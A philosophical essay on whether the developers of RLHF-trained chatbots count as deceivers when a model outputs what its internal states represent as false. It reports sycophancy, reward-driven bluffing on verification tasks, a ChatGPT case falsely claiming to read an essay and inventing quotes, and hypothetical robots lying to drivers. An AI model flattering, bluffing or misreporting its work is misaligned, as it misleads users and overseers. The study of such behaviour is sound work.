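# Developers and organizations as the intenders of trained models' misrepresentations

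## When a trained model says what it does not represent as true

Large language models learn part of their behaviour from reward. People or programs score a model's answers during training, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A false answer can score higher than a true one, so a model trained on the scores may present as true something that its own internal states represent as false. Whether this amounts to deception depends partly on whether anyone intends it. The intention could belong to the model, the people who designed its training, or the company they work for.

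Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan that will fail because each customer costs more to serve than they pay, so growth increases the loss. The model's internal states represent the plan as unsound, but it tells the user that the plan is sound, because answers approving of users' ideas scored higher in training than critical ones. The user believes the answer and invests.

The model's answer is a misrepresentation, which here means an output that presents as true something the model internally represents as false. It is also sycophantic, because it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Calling it deception requires more argument, as does the example's assumption that a model can represent one thing and output another.

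### How reward pulls answers away from the truth

Developers train a chatbot in two main phases, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes for philosophers. In pretraining, the model receives the beginning of an existing text and assigns a probability to each possible next word, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next word more probable. This directly trains the model to produce plausible continuations, whether or not they are true. In fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and further training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores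 highly.

Raters see a model's answer but not what goes on inside the model, so their scores cannot depend on whether the answer matches what the model represents as true. This creates reward pressure, the tendency of training to make outputs more likely because they score well, whether or not they are true. Which outputs training favours then depends heavily on what raters like. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises the best-known finding on this, by Sharma and colleagues. In preference data from the AI company Anthropic, people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and training against models of those preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement with the user.

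*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) describes a model that has to judge whether a program is correct. Tests can confirm that a program has a bug, but not that it has none. So the model receives a fixed reward *b* for the verdict "correct", checked or not, and a reward *r* for the verdict "buggy" only if it also supplies an input on which the program fails, which it manages with probability *p*. On a buggy program, bluffing with "correct" always yields *b*, while the honest attempt yields *pr* on average.

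The training algorithm samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that beat the group's average reward. Suppose a bluff receives reward *b*, and an honest attempt receives *r* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. In a group of *n* answers of which *k* are bluffs, a bluff beats the average by (*n* − *k*)/*n* × (*b* − *pr*) in expectation, and an honest attempt beats it by *k*/*n* × (*pr* − *b*). Training therefore favors bluffs when *b* is greater than *pr* and honest attempts when it is smaller. Neither formula includes what the model represents about the program. For example, if a model finds a working counterexample 70% of the time, and the reward is 1.2 for success and 1 for a bluff, an honest attempt is worth 0.84 on average, so training teaches the model to bluff.

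Bottman and Oblomkov tested the comparison in seven conditions, on logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. No run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Runs below 1 usually collapsed into bluffing unless practice raised the model's success rate fast enough. Correct programs complicate the comparison because training on them also pushes the model towards "correct", and early in training this affects its answers on buggy programs too.

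Reward does not explain all sycophancy, however. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured it in 13 saved versions of models from five lineages, some only pretrained and some also fine-tuned. When the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every pretrained model already shifted towards it, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Dropping an answer because the user objects to it was largely absent from pretrained models but present in every fine-tuned one. So if our user had introduced the plan as excellent, some of the model's approval might come from patterns in ordinary text that nobody scored. Our example stipulates that reward is the cause, but in a real case someone would have to show that.

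### Reading what a model represents

Here, an internal representation is a state inside a model that carries information about whether something is true and that affects what the model does. These conditions match two that Goldstein and Levinstein take from philosophical theories of representation, and testing each one requires a different kind of experiment.

For the first half, researchers use probes, which are small classifiers, usually linear, trained to predict some fact from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while turning input into output). Goldstein and Levinstein's main illustration is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. Probes trained on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Truth probes work the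 same way. Thormann explains in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that researchers feed a model true and false statements, record the activations in its middle layers, and train a classifier to distinguish the two groups. For the business plan, researchers would train a probe on plans already known to be sound or unsound and then apply it to the new one.

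The second half requires interfering with the model. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied twelve open-weight models to find the attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that respond most strongly to false statements. Many of the same heads respond when a user asserts something false. The top-ranked heads overlapped by 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. When Pandey silenced the shared heads in one small model, Gemma-2-2B, sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69% to 70%). The signal evidently helps the model resist a mistaken user, and when the model agrees anyway, something else has outweighed it. Despite the paper's title, Pandey uses "lying" only for a measurable signal and disclaims any conclusion about what the models know or intend.

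### The gap between representation and output

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the business plan. It simulates a shop in which an AI assistant advises a customer who wants a particular feature but can see only prices. The researchers varied whether the assistant saw that feature as present, absent or unknown in the cheapest of three products, which turned 1,200 scenarios into 3,600 cases. They compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction, and used another language model to classify what the assistant claimed.

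When Llama-3-8b, as the assistant, had information showing that the feature was absent, it claimed the feature was present in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% after. When the information was missing, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The statistical association between the information the assistant had and what it claimed fell by about half (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.575 to 0.269). Customer ratings rose, with more than 80% of answers receiving the top rating after RLHF.

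A model might make false claims because training has confused it about the facts. To check this, Liang and colleagues asked the models multiple-choice questions about the same facts and took the probability of the first word of the reply as the model's "internal belief". They found that the models had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. Their index of indifference to truth, which is one minus the absolute correlation between this internal belief and the explicit claim, rose by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1.

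The weak point is the measure of belief. A multiple-choice reply is another output, and a model's answer to a different question is only indirect evidence of what it represents internally. Bottman and Oblomkov measured internal states more directly. In some of their experiments, a model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules, and they deliberately rewarded it for answering "derivable" without a valid proof. Before this training, they fitted a probe to the model's internal states that separated derivable from underivable puzzles. Afterwards, they applied the same probe, unchanged, to ten models that now answered "derivable" to almost every puzzle. These models still represented the distinction internally, since the probe scored a random derivable puzzle higher than a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time.

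The underivable puzzles still scored below the derivable ones on the probe, but their scores had risen. With its original cutoff, the probe classed 55% to 98% of them as derivable, which is also how the models answered. Bottman and Oblomkov read the surviving order as a sign that the models still represent the truth, so they call the behaviour bluffing. One could also emphasize the rise in scores, which makes the models look a little more like someone who has come to believe a convenient view. The probe evidence comes from a single three-billion-parameter model on an artificial task, which is too little to choose between the readings.

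The probe evidence on sycophancy is weaker. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) tests a method for detecting cases in which a truth probe indicates that the user is wrong but the model's final answer sides with the user anyway. The method scored 0.55 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It beat the simpler baselines but could still easily misjudge any single conversation.

### What probes cannot show

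A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and truth may not be the only thing that does. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models, half of them given in the role of one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They tried eight existing probes on these responses, then built three tests in which truth conflicts with another property. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is true but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is false but follows it. A probe that has learned to detect obedience instead of truth will rate "[11]" as more truthful. The other two tests set truth against the likelihood of the wording and against the beliefs of a character the model is playing. Each of the eight probes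 failed at least one test. A new probe with better-chosen training examples passed all three, so the problem is partly in the training data. The new probe could still be confusing truth with a property that these tests don't cover.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if researchers fit a probe only on conversations in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully, "true" and "the answer the instructions call for" have identical labels. More data of this kind would not help separate the two, and the probe's scores are inverted on deceptive conversations. Probes fitted on a mixture of honest and deceptive conversations separated true from false perfectly, even in a model trained with rewards to answer falsely. The paper draws conclusions only about what can be decoded from the model, not about what the model believes or uses. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They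 Say?* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit, that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

Belief requires more than decodable information. Thormann discusses four criteria from Herrmann and Levinstein for treating an internal state as a belief. The state should be accurate where the model is competent, cohere with the model's other such states, take a similar form across subjects, and play a part in producing the model's answers. A good probe score is evidence for the first criterion and, if researchers test the probe on many subjects, for the third. Intention is even harder to establish, because a probe for truth does not measure what the model aims at, if it aims at anything. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for representations in language models quite strong and leave open whether the models have goals and plans. In the case of the business plan, a probe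 could support the claim that the model represents the plan as unsound, but it could not show that the model was trying to fool the user.

### Deception and self-deception

Most philosophers who define deception require that it be intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Thomas Carson's definition is slightly weaker, requiring only that the deceiver not hold the belief. If Michael has no view on whether a dangerous bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, he has deceived her on Carson's definition but not on the traditional one.

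The weaker definition of deception, intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not hold, is better here. The developers have never seen our user's business plan, so they cannot believe that it is unsound. The traditional definition requires that belief, so under it they would not count as deceivers, whatever they intended.

Both versions exclude accidents. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023), which formalizes Carson's definition for AI systems, gives two examples. In the first, a submarine sends another the correct position of a minefield, but noise on the line garbles the message. The sender causes a false belief but does not deceive, because it did not intend that belief. In the second, an umpire mistakenly sees a ball as in, calls it in and convinces the player. This is not deception either, because the umpire shares the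 false belief. A minority of philosophers, including Chisholm and Feehan, allow unintentional deception. Others reserve the word "mislead" for such cases. On the minority view, the chatbot's answer can be deceptive without an intender, meaning a person, group or system whose intention is supposed to explain a misrepresentation.

A trained model whose answer conflicts with its internal states might seem to be deceiving itself, because the conflict lies inside one system. Philosophers traditionally modelled self-deception on the deception of other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), self-deceivers on this account intentionally get themselves to believe something while knowing or truly believing that it is false. This intentionalist account separates self-deception from honest error and makes sense of why we blame people for it, but it also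 produces two paradoxes. The static paradox concerns the resulting state of mind. If I deceive myself into believing that a plan will succeed, I must also believe that it will fail, and it seems impossible to hold both beliefs together in full awareness. The dynamic paradox concerns the process, because I must know my strategy to carry it out, but it cannot work on me if I know it.

Intentionalists answer by dividing the mind. Donald Davidson needed only a boundary between the conflicting attitudes. On his account, the unwelcome belief motivates the person to acquire the opposite one, so it has to stay in place while the new belief forms. David Pears went further and treated the deceiving part as a separate centre of agency. Other philosophers divide the person over time. For example, an official destroys records of a crime and plants false diary entries, counting on a poor memory, and a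 year later reads the diary and sincerely believes they are innocent. Talbott and Bermúdez, discussed in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, drop the contradictory beliefs and keep the intention. On their view, it is enough that someone sets out to acquire a belief they would not have acquired without that intention.

Alfred Mele also denies that self-deception requires an intention to deceive. On his deflationary account, motivated bias is enough. For example, a mother named Allison wants her daughter to have no learning difficulties and so misreads the signs of them. Allison never plans to mislead herself and may never have believed that her daughter has learning difficulties. Mele gives four jointly sufficient conditions for entering self-deception. The belief is false, the person treats the relevant evidence in a motivationally biased way, this bias causes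 the belief in the normal way, and the evidence the person has favours the opposite belief. Mele later added that the person consciously sees a significant chance of being wrong, and that the belief comes from reflective reasoning that the person mistakes for sound.

Bermúdez objects that people do not come to believe everything they strongly want to be true, and that an intention would explain why bias occurs in some cases and not others. Mele replies that whether bias occurs depends on how bad the consequences of a mistake would be. Someone who loves a brand of chocolate will demand a lot of evidence before believing that its makers exploit farmers. The same person would be far more alert to the possibility if they worked for a fair-trade campaign, because wrongly dismissing it would then have worse consequences.

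The dispute matters for trained models because an intentionalist has to find an intention somewhere, while a deflationist needs only a motive and a false belief. Reward pressure might count as a counterpart to motive, though a model shaped by past rewards need not have any desires. The false belief is also hard to locate in the business-plan case, because the model's internal states still mark the plan as unsound and only the user clearly ends up believing it is sound.

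### The argument for the developer as deceiver

If the model supplies no intention, the obvious place to look is the people who built it. Liang and colleagues report that Bergstrom and Ogbunu have already taken this route for a neighbouring concept, defining the "bullshit" of language models by the intent of their designers, on the ground that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. For deception, the argument goes like this:

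1. Intentional deception or intentional self-deception requires an intention that explains the misrepresentation.
2. Neither the training process nor the model has such an intention.
3. The developers, or their laboratory as a group, have intentions that shaped the output.
4. Those intentions have the right content and the right connection to the output.
5. The intender is not the party deceived.

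Therefore the case is deception by the developer and not self-deception by the model.

Premise 1 restricts itself to the intentional kind on purpose. Without the restriction, Mele could reject it at once.

We can grant premise 2 for the sake of argument, though it is far from obvious. Liang and colleagues reject Bergstrom and Ogbunu's view and credit models with an "effective intent", which they infer from the outcomes a system prioritises. For Ward and colleagues, an agent intends an effect if bringing it about was the reason for its choice, so that it would have chosen differently had the effect already been in place. A trained model could pass this behavioural test. But the interesting question is whether the developers' intentions can stand in for a missing intention in the model, and that question arises only if the model has no intention of its own to mislead the user.

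Premise 3 is easy to satisfy because developers train chatbots deliberately. The argument depends mostly on premise 4. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, the researchers deliberately rewarded the false verdict, though even they did not want to fool anyone. In the shop simulation, the designers chose to reward customer satisfaction rather than falsehood itself, but false claims turned out to satisfy customers, so the training also pulled outputs away from the truth.

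Premise 5 looks safe for the business plan, where the user and the developers are different people. The premise also presupposes that somebody is deceived. Deceiving someone requires success, so if the user had not believed the chatbot's answer, there would have been at most an attempt to deceive.

If premise 3 or 4 fails, the intention does not belong to the model instead, because premise 2 rules that out. The user would still hold a false belief and have lost the money, but nobody would have intentionally deceived them.

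## Derived intentionality: what a designer's purposes can give an output

The chatbot's answer, "Your plan is sound", is about a particular business plan. If the model has no mind, the answer can be about the plan only because people have given English words their uses. It doesn't follow that these people endorse the answer, or that its falsehood shows they meant to mislead. The inference is tempting partly because "intentionality", which means being about something, looks like "intention".

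Philosophers call aboutness *intentionality*. A film can be about Paris, for example, while Paris itself is not about anything (Dennett and Haugeland 1987, *Intentionality*). An intention, in the ordinary sense, is a plan or an aim, and Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, warns that people persistently confuse the two. An intention to finish an article by Friday is an example of intentionality because it is about something, but beliefs and judgements are equally good examples. So is the position of the needle on a fuel gauge, which is about the amount of fuel in the tank, although the needle has no plans. If the needle sticks at "full" while the tank is empty, nobody would conclude that someone at the factory wanted it to.

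### Original and derived intentionality

Derived intentionality is aboutness that a thing has only because of the minds that made or use it. The needle on a fuel gauge can be about fuel because people make gauges and read them, and a blue line on a map is about a river because mapmakers and map readers use such lines for rivers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* adds signposts, pictures and words as examples. Original intentionality is aboutness that does not depend on the aboutness of anything else. The thought that there is a river ahead is an example, since it seems to need no interpreter.

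John Searle is the best-known defender of this distinction. As Klawitter explains in *Intentionality of perception*, Searle holds that even a spoken statement represents the world only because mental states already do. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) applies the distinction to language models and compares them with a thermometer, whose reading is about the temperature only because designers and users interpret it that way.

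On one well-known theory, which Speaks sets out, sentences get their aboutness from minds. A speaker means something by intending the audience to form a belief, partly by recognising that intention. A sentence then means, in a community, what its speakers mean or would mean by using it. Because this theory bases all linguistic meaning on intentions, it makes intentionality especially easy to confuse with intention. But the intentions that give a sentence its meaning are those of speakers in general, and they do not guarantee that anyone intends anything by the sentence on a particular occasion.

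Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, states the case against machine understanding in similar terms: a computer's symbols, like smoke signals and writing, mean only what people use them to mean. Haugeland then questions whether this must be true of every machine. A book pays no attention to what is written in it, which is one reason we credit its claims to the author. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them, and change them when it met contrary evidence, which would suggest that the opinions were its own. Sycophantic chatbots do poorly on this test because they drop correct answers when a user objects, even if the user offers no evidence.

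Dennett and Haugeland describe machines that fall between the book and the robot. An encyclopedia that answers typed questions is still a tool, and its answers get their meaning from how people use it. A chess computer has slightly more independent goals, which might include tricking its opponent or hiding what it "knows". On the traditional view, these goals are also derived. If so, designers can give a machine a purpose as well as a subject matter, and that purpose could be to mislead. The argument that developers are the deceivers depends on a purpose of this kind.

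### The coin detector in Panama

Daniel Dennett's best-known example of derived intentionality is the two-bitser, a coin detector that American engineers build for drinks machines to accept US quarters. When a quarter goes in, the device enters a physical state, Q, which we can read as "this is a quarter". A worthless metal slug sometimes puts it in Q too, and we call that a mistake because of what the designers, owners and users want the device to detect. The device's physics doesn't separate mistakes from successes, since slugs of the right kind produce Q as reliably as quarters do.

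Now someone ships the two-bitser to Panama. American mints made the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same metal stock as quarters, and a standard vending machine cannot tell the two coins apart. The device works exactly as before, but in Panama it is supposed to accept quarter-balboas. Accepting a US quarter is now a mistake, even if the casing is still labeled "two-bitser".

In Dennett's view, which follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan, the device's function changes when people select it for a new use, not merely when it is moved. If the holder of the local Pepsi franchise chose the device because it can detect quarter-balboas, then the first one it accepts is a correct detection. But if the device arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although the locals may soon notice that it is useful and adopt it. Whether the device makes an error therefore depends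 on what people have chosen it to do in its present use, even if its designers intended something else.

A chatbot can go through a similar change without being moved to a new setting. Suppose that developers set out to build an adviser and then train it on scores that rise when users are pleased. If it says "Your plan is sound" about a bad plan, the output is an error relative to the goal of good advice, like accepting a slug, but a success relative to the goal of pleasing the user. The Panama example suggests that the model's function depends on why people chose it after training. If the company sees that users return because the model flatters them, and releases it for that reason, then flattery is part of its function, even if the company announces it as an adviser. If the company believes that high scores reflect good advice, the flattery is a fault that it has not noticed.

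The closest match to the coin detector is the reward model, a second model that scores answers during training. Developers want it to accept good answers, as the engineers want the two-bitser to accept quarters. A flattering falsehood that scores well is like a slug that the two-bitser accepts. Through training, a small fault in the reward model can become a regular pattern in the chatbot's answers.

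One could object that training is itself a form of selection and can give outputs a function that nobody chose. Speaks lists a theory from Millikan on which biological function, which needs no designer, determines what an internal state represents. By analogy, the function of approving answers might be to win high scores. But a function that arises this way has no intender, so it does not help show that the developers are deceivers.

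A function of pleasing people is also different from a function of misleading them. The false claims that pleased customers in the shop simulation would have pleased them just as well if they had been true. Misleading people would be the system's function only if someone chose the system because it gives people false beliefs.

Dennett applies the same reasoning to human beings, a step that Searle and others reject. Suppose someone takes Jones, without his knowledge, to a planet of "schmorses", animals that look just like horses, and he sees one. Defenders of original intentionality insist that there is a fact about whether he now has a false belief about a horse or a true one about a schmorse. Dennett thinks there need be no deeper fact here than in the case of the coin detector. He argues that a memorised shopping list has the same status as one on paper. As Nanay (2006) explains, defenders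 of thinking machines usually deny that a computer's intentionality is derived. Dennett instead accepts that it is derived and says that ours is too.

Premise 2 says that neither the training process nor the model has an intention to mislead. If Dennett is right, we can't defend it just by saying that the model's goals all came from its makers, because derived goals may be the only kind there are. Defenders of original intentionality can be much more confident in the premise. But both sides can accept Dennett's account of the two-bitser, which is all we need to work out what a designer's purposes contribute.

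### Where a chatbot's sentences get their meaning

A chatbot's words may get their meaning from people other than its designers. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine a view they call bibliotechnism, which they trace to the psychologist Alison Gopnik. On this view, language models are cultural technologies like libraries and printing presses, with no beliefs, desires or intentions, so their text can have only derivative meaning. A photocopied page of a biography refers to Shakespeare because a causal chain links it to the words the biographer wrote. This is true even if nobody supervises the copying, as when a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident.

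But language models also write sentences that nobody has written before. To show how these could borrow meaning, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, even if no one has ever considered it. Its words inherit their meanings from human text, and the program reliably preserves the grammar that joins them. Large language models are more complicated, but Lederman and Mahowald think something similar is true of them. They write intelligible text when trained on it, and would presumably write gibberish if trained on gibberish. By contrast, if a program that picks single words at random prints a well-formed sentence, that is a fluke, which Lederman and Mahowald compare to wind blowing sand dunes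 into the shape of a sentence.

On this account, "Your plan is sound" gets its meaning mainly from the people who wrote the training text. They have never heard of the user and are not trying to get the user's money. The developers arranged the copying, but the meaning does not come from them.

The developers' intentions might supply the meaning instead. A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has thought about, and the display still means that temperature because its maker intended any number it shows to be a temperature. Perhaps a chatbot's makers have a similarly general intention that its words should be English. Lederman and Mahowald are unconvinced. If Team A builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and Team B builds the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only Team B's model wrote meaningful text.

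Names that models invent are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and give true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably no one in the training data uses it for him, so it cannot have inherited its reference from that data.

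Lederman and Mahowald look for other human attitudes that could supply the reference. The ratings used in fine-tuning seem unnecessary, because they expect models without such training could do the task too. The prompter's intentions also seem unnecessary, because a randomly generated prompt could happen to make the same request. They find the reader's understanding the most promising source, but a reader would understand words written by the wind equally well. A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, so on that view this is evidence that the model has intentions.

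This evidence counts only slightly against premise 2. Intending to use a name for Robespierre is not the same as intending to mislead anyone, and here the user had asked the model to conceal the person's identity as part of a guessing game.

### Is the text meaningful at all?

Some philosophers think that chatbots' words have no meaning, original or borrowed. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) sorts their reasons into three groups. The externalist argument is that words refer through causal chains or social relations that chatbots lack. On one version, a speaker joins such a chain only by intentionally repeating a word. A photocopy made by accident is a good counterexample, since the photocopier intends nothing and the words on the copy still refer.

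The conventionalist argument is that speech has meaning because speakers follow conventions, and following a convention requires being able to do otherwise, which is why driving on the left is a convention and a heartbeat is not. Bernard Williams similarly argued that only someone who could choose to assert something insincerely can assert it sincerely. If this is right, a chatbot can neither lie nor be sincere. Its sentences could still have meaning, because a printing press cannot choose to be insincere either, and the books it prints still contain claims.

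The intentionalist argument is stronger. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, imagine that Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else sees that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. If so, her intention helps to fix what "bat" means here, even though the other meaning is more natural to her listeners. If a model has no intentions, it has none to determine which meaning applies. The problem isn't limited to ambiguous words. "Quite tall" needs a comparison group, and "boot" means different things in British and Canadian English. Our user's plan might be sound for a hobby and unsound for a bank loan. If nobody's intention sets the standard, it may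 be indeterminate whether the chatbot's answer is false.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that little is required for words to have meaning. They hold that social conventions and the mechanics of producing language give human sentences their meanings, and that the same account covers chatbots without crediting them with minds. Even people's words don't always match what they have in mind. If I say "turn left" when I mean right, my words still mean left. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that I at least intended to speak English. But Stone and Stojnić's account fits better with how we treat copies and printouts, and it explains how we can catch a chatbot in an error.

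If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, however, the chatbot's answer is not strictly a misrepresentation, because meaningless marks do not present anything as true. The model could still internally represent the plan as unsound. Mallory stresses that internal representation and meaningful output are separate issues, since a parrot's brain can contain representations even if its speech has no content. The user could also still be deceived. Deception requires intentionally causing a false belief, which can be done without a meaningful sentence, as when a false trail of footprints deceives a detective.

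Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can acquire true beliefs from chatbot output, so presumably people can acquire false ones too. Mallory suggests that users join in a make-believe in which the chatbot speaks, and learn about the real world from it, much as a person learns where Crotone is by hearing that it lies on the arch of the Italian boot. Someone can therefore use an output to deceive people even if the output has no meaning.

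### What would make it deception

Even if the chatbot's answer gets its meaning from people and is false, it does not follow that those people intended to deceive. "Barack Obama was born in 1564" meets both conditions, but nobody intended to deceive anyone with it.

A sign can get its meaning from people and still mislead walkers without anyone having deceived them. At a fork in a footpath, a sign marked "Station" points left, but the station is to the right. A landowner may have put it up that way to keep walkers off the right-hand path, or the local council may have put it up correctly and the wind turned it. In both cases the sign is about the station because of the people who make and read signs, and it sends walkers the wrong way, but only the landowner has deceived anyone. The wind made the council's sign false, although wind cannot produce a meaningful sentence by blowing sand.

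The business-plan chatbot differs from both signs. It is more like a sign that the council mounts on a pivot and turns slightly each week towards whichever path earned more thanks from walkers. Most walkers prefer the downhill path, and they thank the council before they find out where it goes. After a year, the sign points downhill, away from the station. The cause is a rule that the council chose, not the wind, but nobody on the council wanted a walker to miss a train. Reward pressure works in much the same way when raters score an answer before anyone has acted on it.

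The council would be a deceiver like the landowner only if it chose the rule, or kept the sign, in order to give walkers false beliefs. Misleading people would then be the sign's function. The intention could be general. A chess programmer who builds in traps for opponents intends those traps without having imagined every game, just as the thermometer's maker need not have thought of every temperature. A company that trained a chatbot to reassure customers falsely would intend the false reassurance the chatbot gave to a stranger. The developers could therefore intend to deceive our user without knowing about the user's business plan.

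The intention must also explain the particular falsehood. Suppose the landowner points the sign left to mislead walkers, and a storm then swings it towards a third path, which is also wrong. A walker follows the sign and gets lost, as the landowner wanted, but it pointed that way because of the storm. Similarly, a company might deliberately exaggerate what its chatbot can do, while the chatbot's approval of a bad plan comes from habits of agreement it picked up from ordinary text in pretraining. Being dishonest about its product would not make the company the intender of that answer.

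Stone and Stojnić discuss a real case. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of ChatGPT helping her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It called one essay "stunning" without having retrieved it. When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it said it was reading every word, and it quoted lines she had not written. Stone and Stojnić describe such flattery as a natural side effect of training on human preferences, which makes the case resemble the pivoting sign. But they also write that ChatGPT seems designed to encourage the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to credit a conversational program with far more understanding than it has. If OpenAI made ChatGPT talk like an attentive reader so that users would believe it was one, its claim to be reading every word would be much closer to the landowner's sign.

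The screenshots cannot settle this, because they show what ChatGPT wrote, not why OpenAI designed it to write that way. How a company responds to a known fault is better evidence, but still imperfect. Dennett and Haugeland note that engineers can be expected to improve the detector when slugs become common, but sensibly tolerate rare abuses because preventing them would cost more than it saved. Leaving a fault in place does not make it the machine's purpose, though someone who expects the falsehoods and lets them continue may still be to blame.

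## Proxy assertion: speaking through a spokesperson or a machine

A landowner who puts up a false sign chooses every word on it, but a company that sends a spokesperson to a press conference may leave many of the words to the spokesperson. We still say that the company denied a rumour or announced a merger. If chatbots speak for their developers in this way, then the developers told our user that the business plan was sound, even though none of them had seen the plan.

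The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* explains that an assertion is a claim that something is the case. In a proxy assertion, one party (the principal) makes the claim through another (the proxy), who utters the words.

### How a spokesperson commits someone else

In *Proxy Agency*, Ludwig (2017) describes a wider practice in which what one person or group does counts as something another has done. For example, a corporation files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers, and the United States enters into a treaty when the Senate ratifies it.

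Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, applies this to statements. In March 2017, for example, Barack Obama denied through a spokesperson, Kevin Lewis, that anyone in the Obama White House had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. Such a statement commits the principal as if the principal had made it in person, provided that the principal has authorised the proxy to speak and the audience understands the arrangement and knows who has the authority. The principal need not do anything when the proxy speaks, and may be asleep or even dead.

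If the statement is a lie, it is normally the principal's lie. Richard Nixon's spokesman once said on Nixon's behalf that nobody had put a certain decision before the president. Ludwig points out that the spokesman may well have thought this false, but nobody expects spokespeople to believe what they say for someone else. If Nixon knew it was false, Nixon was the one who knowingly spread a falsehood. The argument that developers are the deceivers needs a result like this, in which one party produces the false words and another is to blame for the deceit. (When the principal is a company, we also have to ask whether a group can lie.)

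### Machines that speak for people

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, extends the idea to machines using an example about a child. Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter, Lisa, to buy a bag of whole wheat flour. He doesn't know the price or remember the brands, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa has to speak and adapt well enough to make the purchase, but if someone asks why the family bought whole wheat flour, Bart is the one who should answer.

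Nickel thinks software can stand in for Lisa. Google Maps, for example, can write directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no human has ever considered. Nickel finds it absurd to hold a computer accountable, so responsibility for the text lies with a person, a company or nobody.

Bart's case is easy because he asked for flour and Lisa bought flour. On Nickel's account, he is responsible for the purchase as long as she does her job adequately. If she buys fireworks instead, Bart may have to return them, but he didn't order fireworks by sending her for flour. The chatbot that approves a bad plan is more like Lisa buying fireworks, at least if its developers wanted it to give good advice.

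Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, give a more detailed account of how a machine could speak for an organisation. They imagine a German municipality whose automated system, Traffic I, photographs speeding cars and posts letters demanding €50. The letters convey information in words, but Green and Michel doubt that Traffic I asserts anything, because it has no beliefs or objectives. The municipality then switches to RobotCops, mobile robots that stop drivers, ask about the circumstances, and choose between a warning and a fine of up to €20. Green and Michel argue that we would best explain the robots' behaviour by crediting them with beliefs and objectives. In their view, a RobotCop performs speech acts on the police department's behalf as long as what it says stays within the department's commitments. Their conclusion is about machines that someone could build, not any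 they know to exist.

An organisation can have commitments about people it has never heard of. If a state taxes income at 6%, it is already committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000, and a tax collector who writes to that person is stating that commitment. A traffic fine likewise follows from the department's rules and the driver's speed. But a model's statement "Your plan is sound" does not follow from the user's plan and the developers' commitments. Any relevant commitment they have is presumably to accurate advice, which would have been that the plan is not sound.

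In other cases the designers want the falsehood. Green and Michel imagine RobotCops that sometimes tell drivers who dispute a charge that the radar registered them at 10 km/h over the limit, whether or not it did. The robots do this at random, 25% of the time, to avoid getting caught. In Nickel's example, a coffee retailer pays the engineers of a car navigation system to misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. We know that the people behind these machines intend to deceive drivers because someone decided that the machine should give false information. We would know this even if the machine were not a proxy.

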